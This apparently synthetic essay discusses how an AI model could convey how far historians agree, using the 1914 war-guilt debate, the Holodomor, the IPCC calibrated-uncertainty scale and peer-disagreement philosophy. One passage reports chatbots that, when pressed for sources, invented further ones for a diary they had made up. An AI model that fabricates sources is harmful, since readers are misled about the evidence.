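# How AI assistants should convey how far historians agree

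## What historians agree on and where they divide

Historians agree on some claims about the past much more than others. Nearly all specialists accept certain claims, most lean one way on others, and they have argued over some for generations without any view prevailing. An AI assistant that answers every history question in the same tone hides these differences. It could show them by grading expert agreement on a fixed scale, by weighing the evidence and stating its own confidence, or by laying out the rival accounts and letting the reader judge. Each approach requires knowing exactly what historians agree or disagree about, which is less obvious than it sounds.

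### One question, several claims

A question about the past usually involves several claims. Someone who asks about a massacre may want to know what happened, how many people died, why the killers acted, who was responsible, and whether "massacre" is the right word. Historians can be unanimous on one of these and divided on another. They usually agree most about what happened and less about who was responsible and what to call it. The debate over the outbreak of the First World War, which has lasted more than a century, mostly fits this pattern, with one partial exception.

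The sequence of events is settled. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain went to war with Germany on 4 August. Austria-Hungary waited until 6 August to declare war on Russia because its chief of staff wanted more time to mobilise. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, an entry in an online encyclopedia written by historians, and *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, give the same dates wherever they overlap. *Guilt or Responsibility?*, the historian Annika Mombauer's 2015 review of the whole debate, at one point prints the Austrian declaration as 28 June, but readers would see this as a slip, which any collection of documents corrects, rather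 than a rival interpretation.

Death tolls are less certain. In *War Losses* (2014), published in 1914-1918-online, Antoine Prost puts military deaths at just over 10 million, while the three earlier totals he cites all fall between 9.1 and 9.5 million. Part of the gap comes from better records and part from definitions. Prost counts some 180,000 Russian prisoners who died in captivity, but leaves out more than 38,000 American soldiers who died of illness before crossing the Atlantic. Disease killed about 467,000 men in the Ottoman army, so the Ottoman total can double depending on whether they count as war dead. Estimates of civilian deaths are far more conjectural. Those Prost reprints for the United Kingdom range from about 31,000 to 600,000, and he says he is not convinced such figures are worth much.

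Historians agree more about why the war came than their long quarrel suggests. According to Mombauer, most now hold that the war was avoidable, that it resulted from the choices of particular leaders rather than from alliances or arms races, and that none of those leaders wanted a world war lasting years. She also writes that historians are nowhere near a consensus on why war broke out. Both statements can be true because historians can agree that decisions caused the war and still disagree about which decisions. The agreement is fairly recent. In the 1930s, the accepted explanation was that impersonal forces had carried Europe into war, a view historians now reject.

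Historians divide most over who was responsible for the First World War. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer challenged the comfortable view of the 1930s by arguing that Germany's leaders had planned a war of aggression from December 1912, partly to escape pressure for reform at home. His opponents, some of them veterans of the war, accused him of disgracing his own country. Few historians ever accepted his whole thesis, but by the 1980s they generally agreed that Germany bore a larger share of responsibility than the other great powers. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark turned attention to Serbia, Russia and France and declined to look for a culprit. Sean McMeekin had already put the main responsibility on Russia. Max Hastings replied that the case against Germany remained overwhelming, while Thomas Otte described a near-collective failure of statecraft. William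 Mulligan, in 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, calls each consensus in this debate "fragile and short-lived", and Mombauer (2024), in *The Causes of the First World War*, still treats the question as contested.

Hardly any historian now argues that one state alone was to blame for the First World War. Even Fischer did not, although his critics often wrote as if he had.

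Mombauer reports that, since Clark's book, historians have generally agreed that "guilt" is an unhelpful term for the outbreak of war in 1914, and that most are more comfortable with "responsibility". They agree less about who was responsible than about which word to use.

On 24 and 25 July 1914 the Russian government decided on preparations for a partial mobilisation. Historians agree on the dates but disagree about the purpose. McMeekin holds that a partial mobilisation was never a real option and that the announcement was a smokescreen for the benefit of Paris and London. Gerd Krumeich, following David Stevenson, reads the same decision as armed diplomacy, a show of readiness that left room for talks. Keith Neilson adds that preparing to defend oneself is different from striking first. A single document can establish a date, but historians have to infer intentions from many documents,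 some of them written to mislead. Assigning blame also depends on a view of what a threatened state is entitled to do.

### Three grades and two errors

A claim is settled when nearly all qualified specialists accept it and dissent is marginal. Strictly used, "consensus" refers only to settled claims. A claim is a majority view when most specialists accept it but there is serious dissent. A claim is disputed when specialists are divided and no view dominates.

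The grades apply to individual claims rather than whole topics. "The origins of the First World War are disputed" is true in general, but it is a poor reply to someone who asked who declared war on whom. The Austrian declaration of 28 July is settled. In the 1980s, at least a majority of historians held that Germany bore the largest share of responsibility. That claim is harder to grade today. Mombauer quotes many historians on either side, but a review essay doesn't count how many hold each view, so "disputed" looks like the safer label.

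An answer can understate or overstate how far historians agree. False balance presents a settled claim as if experts were divided on it, as in the invented example "Historians continue to debate whether German troops invaded Belgium in August 1914." False consensus presents a claim as settled when qualified experts are divided, as in "Historians agree that Germany was chiefly to blame for the First World War."

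Neither error depends on which side the answer favours. The second sentence would be just as wrong if it stated that historians agree all the powers were equally to blame. It might sound more up to date, because in 2012 the historian Holger Afflerbach summed up Clark's book in *Der Spiegel* by writing that the Germans were guilty, but no more so than others. Many German readers and historians took that as the new verdict. Historians elsewhere found it less persuasive, and several in Germany soon objected in print.

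A view that most historians hold is the easiest kind to misrepresent, because a small change of wording is enough. If an assistant leaves out "most", the view sounds settled, and if it writes "historians disagree", they sound evenly split.

### Revision and revisionism

The grades change over time, as the story of 1914 shows, so it is hard to know how to treat someone who challenges a settled claim. The challenger may be among the first in an ordinary change of opinion among historians, or may be someone no evidence would persuade. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, in *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, offers a way to tell the two apart.

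Tucker sees revision as normal work in historiography, which is historians' writing about the past. Some revision comes from new evidence, and some comes from a change in what seems significant. After totalitarian states rose in the twentieth century, for example, historians took a new interest in the Anabaptists who had ruled Münster in the sixteenth. Revision can also come from a change in values, as when critics reassess a neglected painter. In the debate over 1914, historians did new work on the German army's war plans because military planning papers became available after the Communist regimes fell. Clark wrote that after the siege of Sarajevo and the massacre at Srebrenica in the 1990s, it became harder to see Serbia merely as a victim of great-power politics.

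Revisionism also changes what counts as significant and good, but new evidence does not change it. Tucker's main example is Holocaust denial. When shown the German paperwork, the remains of the camps and the testimony of survivors, deniers claim that a conspiracy forged the documents, built the ruins and coached the witnesses. When that defence fails, they attack the standards of proof, saying that the winners write history and that the losers are entitled to their own version.

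Tucker contrasts the deniers with the German historian Ernst Nolte, who accepted the evidence for the Holocaust but presented Nazism as in part a response to Bolshevism. Tucker thinks the causal link is weak and the moral tendency bad, and he compares Nolte to a defence lawyer pleading mitigation after the conviction. Still, he counts Nolte as a historian, though possibly a bad one, and the deniers as fabricators. Nolte and his opponents agreed on the events, which the deniers reject, and differed over the layers of causes and responsibility.

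Tucker judges whether a claim is revisionism by how it relates to the evidence, not by whether it is strange or alleges a plot, since conspiracies do happen. He discusses a 1991 Czech book that claimed the communist secret police had invented Charter 77, the Czechoslovak dissident movement, and had later divided the spoils of power with its leaders. The book's evidence was that members of the old elites and some dissidents did well after the 1989 revolution, but no document or witness connected that outcome with a deal. Tucker's alternative is that totalitarian governments destroy rival elites, so few other people are available to take over when those governments collapse. That would produce the same continuity without a plot, and it also covers other post-communist countries.

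The test is hard to apply in a chat because it concerns how people treat evidence over time, and a single assertion that a user has read somewhere reveals little about that. The word "revisionist" is also ambiguous, because historians commonly use it for anyone who revises an earlier account. 1914-1918-online describes *The Sleepwalkers* as revisionist in this broader sense, but it is not revisionist in Tucker's. Clark built his case on sources in many languages, and critics who complained that he had left out much of the evidence about Germany's scheming before the war were treating the book as one that answers to evidence. An assistant that took the word "revisionist" as a warning sign would wrongly group Clark with writers who disregard evidence.

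### Historians, governments and the public

Agreement among historians is easy to confuse with official recognition or popular belief. Article 231 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles is a clear case of official recognition. In it, the Allies had Germany accept "the responsibility of Germany and her allies" for the loss and damage of the war. Mulligan explains that the American delegation put the article in so that the demand for reparations would rest on a legal claim instead of the right of victory alone. The German foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, called it the "war guilt clause" and so turned a statement of liability into one about national honour.

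The article was not based on agreement among historians. The diplomatic archives were still largely closed, and many scholars moved away from the article's position after working through the documents that were published. Governments also influenced them. The German Foreign Office set up a section to fight the article, paid for journals and lecture tours, and published more than forty volumes of documents. The editors of those volumes left out some of the Kaiser's more revealing marginal notes and falsified other papers.

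When parliaments and courts pronounce on the past, they apply a legal definition or serve a political purpose, so their verdicts may follow historians' conclusions, precede them or contradict them. "The Treaty of Versailles held Germany and its allies responsible" is a settled statement about the treaty, but it doesn't establish what historians think about July 1914.

Popular belief is different again, and it varies by country. When YouGov asked Britons about the war a century after it ended, 53% blamed Germany and Austria-Hungary, 18% blamed both sides equally and 2% blamed Britain, France and Russia. In Germany, a Forsa poll from January 2014, cited in the historian Wolfram Wette's *Seit hundert Jahren umkämpft* (2014), found that 58% thought their country was no more to blame than others. The German translation of Clark's book had come out a few months earlier and was selling in the hundreds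 of thousands. The two polls used different questions and were taken several years apart, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But an assistant that relied on public opinion to decide what is "generally accepted" could easily give one verdict in English and another in German, even though the state of the scholarship was the same.

### Why assistants raise the stakes

Writers of textbooks and encyclopedias have always had to decide how firmly to word a claim. The problem matters more with AI assistants because very many people use them and each user typically gets one fluent answer in one voice. A reader in a bookshop in 2014 would have found Clark, Hastings and McMeekin on the same table, and could see from the covers that they disagreed. The books also had footnotes, which Tucker regards as the link between what a historian writes and the evidence for it. An assistant's answer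 usually has no bibliography unless the user asks for one or the system searches the web, and asking does not always help. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, the historian Jordan Sand (2026) pressed two chatbots for their sources on a wartime diary whose contents they had made up, and both made up more.

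## The case for grading expert agreement on a fixed scale

An AI assistant can show how far historians agree by labeling its claims with a few defined terms and using each term the same way every time. Ordinary phrases such as "many historians believe", "it is widely accepted" and "scholars generally think" have no agreed order of strength, so a reader who sees one in an answer about the fall of Rome and another in an answer about the Black Death can't tell which claim has more support. If "settled" means the same thing everywhere, the reader can compare the two answers. The reader can also catch mistakes that a vague phrase like "widely accepted" makes hard to refute. If a claim is labeled "settled", many recent books by specialists who reject it are enough to show that the label is wrong.

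A fixed scale also requires the grader to split a question into separate claims before answering it, because each grade applies to a single claim.

Climate scientists have tested this idea for longer than researchers in any other field. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose volunteer authors assess published research for 195 governments. Its first working group covers the physical science, the second covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and the third covers ways to cut emissions. Their reports contain thousands of claims from very different disciplines, and the authors mark many of those claims with words from a shared list.

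### How the IPCC scale works

The current rules come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when it consists of several consistent, independent lines of good quality. The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high. Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011), in *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties*, explain that agreement means consensus across the scientific community, not just among the chapter's authors. They also distinguish agreement from consistency, since evidence can be consistent and still poor.

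The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, from "limited evidence, low agreement" to "robust evidence, high agreement". The cells where the two ratings differ are the most useful for history. Agreement is high but evidence is limited for the Greek sailor Pytheas's voyage to Britain in the fourth century BC. Historians generally accept that he got there, but his book is lost and they know it only through later writers, some of them hostile. On responsibility for the war of 1914, historians have many published documents but agree on little. A single word such as "disputed" wouldn't show whether historians lack sources or read the same sources differently.

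Next, the team combines its ratings of evidence and agreement into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but there is no fixed rule for converting them, and two teams may give different levels to findings with the same ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve "low" and "very low" for matters of major concern, and ask authors to explain why they are reporting such findings.

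If the evidence supports a probability, the team can also use a likelihood term:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose, so anything rated "very likely" is also "likely". Authors may add a few finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95% and above.

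Likelihood is the chance of an outcome, while confidence describes how good the grounds for a finding are. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Someone handed an unfamiliar bent coin might also say 50% while knowing almost nothing about it. So the guidance bars authors from using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, and warns against reading confidence as a probability. A likelihood term normally presupposes high or very high confidence, and authors have to say so if their confidence is lower. In history, likewise, when no source describes how a minor king died, the honest report is that nobody knows. Saying "there is a 50% chance he was poisoned" would be a different and much stronger claim.

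The case for keeping the two scales separate is practical. Readers who see a number may assume it was calculated, and for many findings it wasn't. To critics, forbidding a number seems arbitrary, because on the Bayesian view of probability a person's confidence that a claim is true is itself a probability. They may well be right as a matter of philosophy.

Two other rules matter as much as the vocabulary. Where evidence and understanding are overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier. An assistant badly needs this rule, because readers who saw the date of the Austrian declaration of war marked "very high confidence" would wonder what the doubt was. Authors must also provide a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind each key finding, so that readers who doubt a "high" grade can check its basis and dispute it.

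Other fields grade their claims too. Kause (2022) notes that the equivalent body for biodiversity, IPBES, has its own calibrated language, and medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is.

### From 2000 to the seventh assessment

According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, only the physical scientists of Working Group I used set terms for uncertainty in the first IPCC report. Working Group II added confidence statements in the second. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance, for the Third Assessment Report. It attached numbers to confidence levels, with "very high" meaning a probability of at least 95%. The guidance for the Fourth Assessment defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and included a separate likelihood scale.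 Working Groups I and II then used the two numerical scales inconsistently. The 2010 guidance note removed the numbers from the confidence levels.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report kept the 2010 rules, and its flow chart (*Box 1.1, Figure 1*) takes the reader through the same steps. This stability lets readers track how confidence changes from one report to the next. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate, which leaves a later reader guessing how sure it was. In 2007 it judged it very likely (at least 90%) that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and in 2013 it judged a similar claim about human influence extremely likely (at least 95%). The change is small, but anyone can see it. Historians' opinion about July 1914 has moved much further since the 1960s, but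 without a fixed scale, a historian has to write a review essay to show it.

The Seventh Assessment will probably use the same scale. The IPCC (2025) record of a December 2024 scoping meeting lists twelve topics that cut across the working groups, and uncertainty language isn't one of them. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which members of a steering committee wrote for a February workshop and which the Panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note. One aim of the workshop was to ask how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, who helped build the system, find that applying the scale often comes down to expert judgement instead of a process others could repeat. They propose an updated version for evidence about climate policy.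 Reviewers were due to comment on the first Working Group I draft between August and October 2026, but governments have yet to agree when the reports will appear. They put off the decision again in early December, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

### Is history in the position of Working Group III?

In the Fourth Assessment, Working Group III used only the evidence and agreement terms and rejected the rest of the vocabulary. Many of its authors were economists and other social scientists, and Mastrandrea and colleagues report that the group made this choice because of the nature of its disciplines. The IPCC had already acknowledged in its 2005 guidance that information and analysis in the social sciences differ a good deal from those in the natural sciences. When the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed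 the IPCC in 2010, it recommended that all three groups adopt Working Group III's approach and add probabilities where they could.

The likelihood table is also of little use for most historical claims, because nobody can rerun the July crisis and count how often war follows. Exceptions include radiocarbon dates and some population estimates, which come with error ranges. The evidence and agreement ratings are easier to apply, because historians already ask whether their sources are independent. Three chronicles that all copied a lost fourth count as one line of evidence, however many manuscripts survive.

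The economists in Working Group III also disagreed about which facts about past economic development a good model should reproduce. Historians can disagree in a similar way. One may think an account of 1914 must above all explain Austria's determination to fight Serbia, while another thinks it must explain why this Balkan crisis spread when earlier ones had not. They will weigh the same archive differently, and more documents won't necessarily bring them together. A scale that rates evidence and agreement separately can at least record this disagreement accurately.

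The harder objection is that a fixed scale leaves out work that can't be graded. *Uncertainty* argues that if every key finding in an IPCC report must carry a calibrated term, work that can't carry one, such as an anthropologist's close study of a single community, stops counting as a source of key findings. An assistant that graded everything might similarly favour dates and death tolls over what the French Revolution meant to the people who lived through it. A defender of grading can reply that the scale should apply only to claims that could be true or false, and that interpretations should be left ungraded and attributed to the historians who offer them. I think this reply works, but it greatly limits the scale's use, because many of the questions people ask about history call for interpretation.

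### How evenly the graders grade

Defined terms are useful only if people use them well. *Uncertainty* draws on a 2020 study by Scott Janzwood, who counted the calibrated terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people who had written or overseen the two later ones. Confidence terms made up between 79% and 98.5% of the calibrated terms in the summaries for policymakers. Evidence and agreement terms were almost absent from the summaries, though authors still used them often in the chapters. Statements of low certainty were also less common in the summaries than in the chapters.

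The interviews showed why. Most authors treated the nine-cell grid as a conversion formula, but two thought a confidence level also expressed a willingness to stand behind the finding. Most took likelihood to be the output of a particular model, which they then had to judge separately, while one saw "very likely" and "very confident" as much the same thing. Some teams added the labels after writing their text. One author had to keep rewording sentences to avoid "likely" in its everyday sense. Several blamed lack of time, since most of them did the work unpaid on top of their jobs.

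Low-certainty findings were also less likely to appear because governments approve the summaries line by line, and authors knew that delegates would ask why a weak claim was there. Delegates also use the vocabulary for their own ends. In 2021 Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "unequivocally" and argued that "dominant" was not calibrated language, while Germany's asked why a statement was only "virtually certain" when it could be stated as fact.

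These findings weaken the claim that a fixed scale means the same thing everywhere, but they don't refute it. Janzwood's interviewees nearly all supported the system and mostly wanted more direction. An assistant would have the advantage of being one grader instead of hundreds, and it would not have to fit the work into weekends. But it would be under the same pressure to produce tidy results, because a short answer has little room for weak claims, and an answer that keeps only the well-supported ones will make a divided field look united.

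Whether an assistant should assign grades at all is a separate question. In the workshop material, members of the IPCC steering committee write that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings. They argue that the task requires human judgement, including knowledge experts haven't yet published, and that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. They attribute such limits to the systems' architecture and expect that incremental improvements won't remove them, though this is a prediction rather than a test result. Their concern about unpublished knowledge seems to apply less to history, where most of the relevant arguments are in books.

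A more serious problem is that no panel publishes grades for history as a whole. In climate science, teams of specialists assign the grades and reviewers challenge them, so an assistant can simply quote the result. Outsiders can also test language models against those grades, as *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) did with IPCC statements and their confidence levels. For history, an assistant would have to work out its own grades, and its user would be the first person to review them.

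### Scales already used on the past

Some parts of the discipline do have fixed scales, and their record is mixed.

Seshat, a databank begun in 2011, records features of past societies so that researchers can compare them. AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* uses Seshat to test language models with 36,577 questions about whether a named state or society had a given feature in a given period. Each answer is one of four codes: present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent. Suppose the question is whether a kingdom had full-time officials. A surviving list of salaried scribes would justify "present". If archaeologists had found only large storehouses and standard seals, specialists might reasonably deduce that there were officials, and the code would be "inferred present". The codes describe evidence rather than agreement, but they separate what a source attests from what a scholar concludes from it,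 a distinction that most prose answers blur.

A label's meaning can be lost when researchers analyse the data. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used the Seshat database to argue in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods came after complex societies. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that the result depended on treating missing values as "absent", and Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. For many early societies, no writing survives that could have mentioned such gods, so "no record" and "no gods" needed separate codes throughout the analysis.

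Since 1966, the United Bible Societies' *Greek New Testament*, an edition made for translators, has printed a grade from A to D beside each difference between ancient manuscripts that matters for translation. In the fourth edition (1993), A means that the text is certain, B that it is almost certain, C that the committee had difficulty deciding, and D that it had great difficulty. The editors give an A to their judgement that the story of the woman taken in adultery was not originally part of John's Gospel. The words "Son of God" in the first verse of Mark get a C. A translator with no training in manuscripts can see which decision is safer. Bruce Metzger, a member of the committee, wrote a companion volume that gives the reasons for each decision and, in places, includes signed notes from members who disagreed.

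Kent Clarke found in *Textual Optimism* (1997) that A grades still rose from under a tenth of the total in the third edition to over a third in the fourth, although the printed Greek text was the same in both. The editors had changed their selection of passages and revised the definitions, but an A now meant "certain" rather than "virtually certain", which should have made it harder to earn. Clarke concluded that the committee had grown more optimistic without enough new evidence to justify it. Readers could discover this only because the scale was fixed and in print, which is a point in favour of fixed scales. However, a translator with only the fourth edition would not have known about the rise.

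The Jesus Seminar drew far more criticism. Robert Funk, an American biblical scholar, founded it in 1985. Its members voted on each saying attributed to Jesus by dropping coloured beads into a box. Red meant Jesus undoubtedly said it or something very like it, and pink meant he probably said something like it. Grey meant he did not say it, though the ideas were close to his own, and black meant it came from a later or different tradition. *The Five Gospels* (1993) printed the sayings in these colours, with only about 18% in red or pink.

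Critics such as Luke Timothy Johnson and Richard Hays objected that the members had chosen themselves and did not represent New Testament scholarship, so that the colours looked like the profession's verdict when they were only the group's. N. T. Wright criticised the arithmetic. The Seminar scored a red vote as 3, pink as 2, grey as 1 and black as 0, then divided the average by three to get a figure between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.25 and up to 0.5 was printed in grey. If 58% of members vote pink and 42% vote black, the average is 1.16, which gives 0.39, so the saying is printed in grey. Grey means that Jesus didn't say it, even though most of the voters thought he probably did and none of them chose grey. Similarly, the parable of the two sons in Matthew won a majority of red and pink votes and still appeared in grey.

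An assistant could easily make the mistake of averaging opposing views. If half of the specialists hold that a ruler ordered a massacre and half hold that subordinates acted alone, the assistant might write that the ruler was "partly responsible", which neither half believes. It should grade the question "disputed" and then state both positions.

### One question graded in full

"Was the Soviet famine of 1932–33 in Ukraine a genocide?" is a good test because it contains at least four claims, and a one-word answer is bound to mislead. Ukrainians call the famine the Holodomor, roughly "killing by hunger".

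There is no serious doubt that a famine happened. Soviet officials denied it for half a century, but survivors' testimony, diplomats' reports, police files and census data independently confirm it.

The death toll is less certain. Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), written while the Soviet archives were closed, put deaths in Ukraine at about 5 million. Demographers later produced lower estimates from census and registration records. Jacques Vallin and colleagues (2002) estimated 2.6 million excess deaths, and Omelian Rudnytskyi and colleagues (2015) estimated 3.9 million. These estimates differ partly because the teams allowed differently for migration and unregistered deaths. Rudnytskyi and colleagues also count 600,000 births that never took place, which people often mistakenly add to the death toll. These reconstructions don't support the 7 to 10 million deaths given in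 some public statements, including a 2003 joint declaration by members of the United Nations.

Historians broadly agree that Soviet policy was a principal cause of the 1932–33 famine. The state forced peasants into collective farms, set grain quotas the farms could not meet, and took the grain anyway. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), give real weight to bad weather and a poor harvest, and Mark Tauger gives it more, yet all three hold the regime responsible. Natalya Naumenko (2021) calculated that weather could explain only about 8% of the excess deaths. An assistant can safely call Soviet policy "a principal cause", but historians would dispute "the only cause".

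Specialists disagree about intent. In November 1932 the authorities in Ukraine began to blacklist villages that missed their quotas, cutting off their supplies of goods. In January 1933 Stalin and Molotov ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a neighbouring region with many Ukrainians, in search of food. Andrea Graziosi argues that the famine began as an unplanned result of policy, and that from the autumn of 1932 Stalin used it to break Ukraine. Norman Naimark also concludes that it was genocide. Andrei Markevich, Naumenko and Nancy Qian found that death rates rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in an area, even outside Ukraine, which suggests bias in how the state took grain. Davies and Wheatcroft, however, found no evidence that Stalin set out to starve Ukrainians, and note that Moscow cut the quotas several times and sent some grain back in 1933.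 Hiroaki Kuromiya thinks the evidence is insufficient. About 1.5 million people also died in Kazakhstan, a larger share of the population than in Ukraine.

The dispute is partly about the definition of genocide. The UN Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Michael Ellman (2007) argued that whether the famine was genocide depends on how strictly one reads this definition, and that a loose reading would make many other events genocides too. Anne Applebaum, in *Red Famine* (2017), holds that the famine fits the broader idea of Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word, better than it fits the convention as states have come to interpret it. Under the IPCC guidance, authors can grade a conditional finding separately from its condition, so "if Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a national group, this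 was genocide" can be nearly certain while historians still dispute the condition.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famine caused mass death in Soviet Ukraine | Robust | High | Settled |
| It killed roughly 2.5 to 4 million people there | Medium | Medium | Majority |
| Soviet policy was a principal cause | Robust | High | Settled |
| Soviet leaders intended to destroy Ukrainians as a national group | Medium | Low | Disputed |

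The evidence on intent rates as medium because the orders themselves survive in quantity but none of them states such an aim, so historians have to infer it. These grades come from reading specialists and not from a poll of them. A short answer built on the table might run as follows:

> It is settled among historians that a famine killed millions of people in Soviet Ukraine in 1932–33, and that Soviet policy, especially forced collectivisation and the seizure of grain, was a principal cause. Most demographic estimates fall between about 2.5 and 4 million deaths. Historians dispute whether the famine was genocide because they disagree about intent. Those who call it genocide point to measures that hit Ukraine especially hard, such as the order that stopped starving peasants from leaving. Others reply that no known document shows a plan to destroy Ukrainians, and that Soviet policy also starved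 Kazakhs and Russians. Some think the answer depends on how strictly one defines genocide.

The answer opens with the point the user asked about and uses "disputed" and "settled" in their fixed senses. Because each grade applies to one claim, a critic can challenge one grade without rejecting the others. Someone who thinks "disputed" is wrong would need to show that the doubters are now marginal among people who work on the subject. A scholar in Kyiv might well try, since most historians in Ukraine call the famine genocide. The grade would change if only historians in Ukraine counted as specialists.

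## The case for the assistant weighing the evidence itself

A person who asks whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation wants to know about Stalin, and the answer "disputed" only describes opinion among historians. According to the second view of how an assistant should answer, it should judge whether the claim is true and treat expert opinion as one piece of evidence. Expert opinion is often the best evidence an outsider has, but letters, census returns and police orders are evidence too. An honest assistant would weigh all of it, say how confident it is and give its reasons, even when most historians disagree with its conclusion.

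An assistant that weighs the evidence itself can sometimes recognize that a majority of experts is probably wrong, as it could have in the dispute over Sally Hemings's children. Thomas Jefferson enslaved Hemings at Monticello, his estate in Virginia, and in 1873 her son Madison stated in print that Jefferson was his father. Well into the 1990s, most Jefferson biographers rejected this and instead believed Jefferson's white grandchildren, who named one or other of his nephews as the father. In *Thomas Jefferson and Sally Hemings* (1997), the legal scholar Annette Gordon-Reed argued that biographers had tested Madison Hemings's account much harder than the grandchildren's. She also stressed that Jefferson had been at Monticello about nine months before each known birth. Other historians could have checked all of this in print. An assistant reporting expert agreement in 1997 would have said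 that the majority thought Jefferson was not the father, and if it had also weighed the evidence, it could have added that this view was probably mistaken. A DNA test supported Gordon-Reed a year later.

Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, notes that if a theory's credibility comes from evidence, a better-supported theory stays more credible even when only a minority holds it. He also warns that for every Galileo there are hundreds of forgotten, misguided contrarians. So anyone who wants the assistant to weigh the evidence itself needs to explain how far it should trust its own reading when competent people read the same evidence differently.

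Philosophers have debated this since the early 2000s under the name of peer disagreement. Kelly (2006) opens one of the founding papers, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, by asking how far a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced President Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb. He assumes that the question has a correct answer, even though well-qualified historians disagree about it. He calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equals in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Philosophers in this debate usually express confidence as a credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

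### Moving towards a peer

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

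On the equal-weight view, a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. M. A. Weber explains that, on the standard reading, the two peers should average their credences. If one historian gives a claim a credence of 0.8 and an equally able colleague who has read the same documents gives it 0.4, both should move to 0.6.

The best argument for the view that peers who disagree should give each other's judgments equal weight comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Kelly (2011) quotes it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* in order to answer it. Suppose that whenever two peers disagree, each is entitled to be 70% confident that he is right. After a hundred disagreements, each would expect to have been right in about seventy, and could conclude that he was the better judge, even though he had checked his answers only against themselves. Elga thinks this is absurd, and it is hard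 to defend.

Christensen doubts that two peers can accept that both are being reasonable and carry on as before. He describes two doctors who have studied the same patient and the same literature. One gives 65% to theory A and 35% to theory B, and the other reverses the figures. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. The first doctor can hardly admit that his colleague's figures are equally well supported and then prescribe the treatment because his own happen to differ. An assistant would be in a similar position, though with lower stakes, if it called two readings of July 1914 equally well supported and then endorsed one of them.

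Applying the equal-weight view to every clever opponent would seem to require people to give up most of their convictions about politics, philosophy and history. Elga replies that people seldom have reason to count such opponents as peers, because a disputed question is usually connected to many others on which the two sides also disagree. A follower of Fischer who thinks Clark wrong about Serbia, Russian mobilisation and German war plans already has grounds for doubting Clark's overall judgement of 1914. Elga's reply can look like permission to listen only to one's own side. It also helps an assistant less than it helps a historian, unless the assistant has reached firm conclusions on the surrounding questions too.

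Kelly's main objection to the equal-weight view is that once peers disagree, the evidence no longer affects what they should believe. Suppose the documents make a claim unlikely, so that 0.2 is the right credence. One historian sees this, but her colleague overrates the documents' support for the claim and arrives at 0.8. If both move to 0.5, the historian who read the documents correctly has to shift as far as the one who misread them. Kelly adds a case in which both peers are wrong. The evidence supports only 0.3, but one is at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they average their credences, then on the equal-weight view 0.8 becomes the reasonable credence, even though they have done nothing but compare two mistaken ones.

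### Whether the view defeats itself

Philosophers also disagree about the equal-weight view. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes the view would therefore have to believe it less. If a supporter who is 90% confident in it meets an equally able critic who is 10% confident, the supporter would have to drop to 50%.

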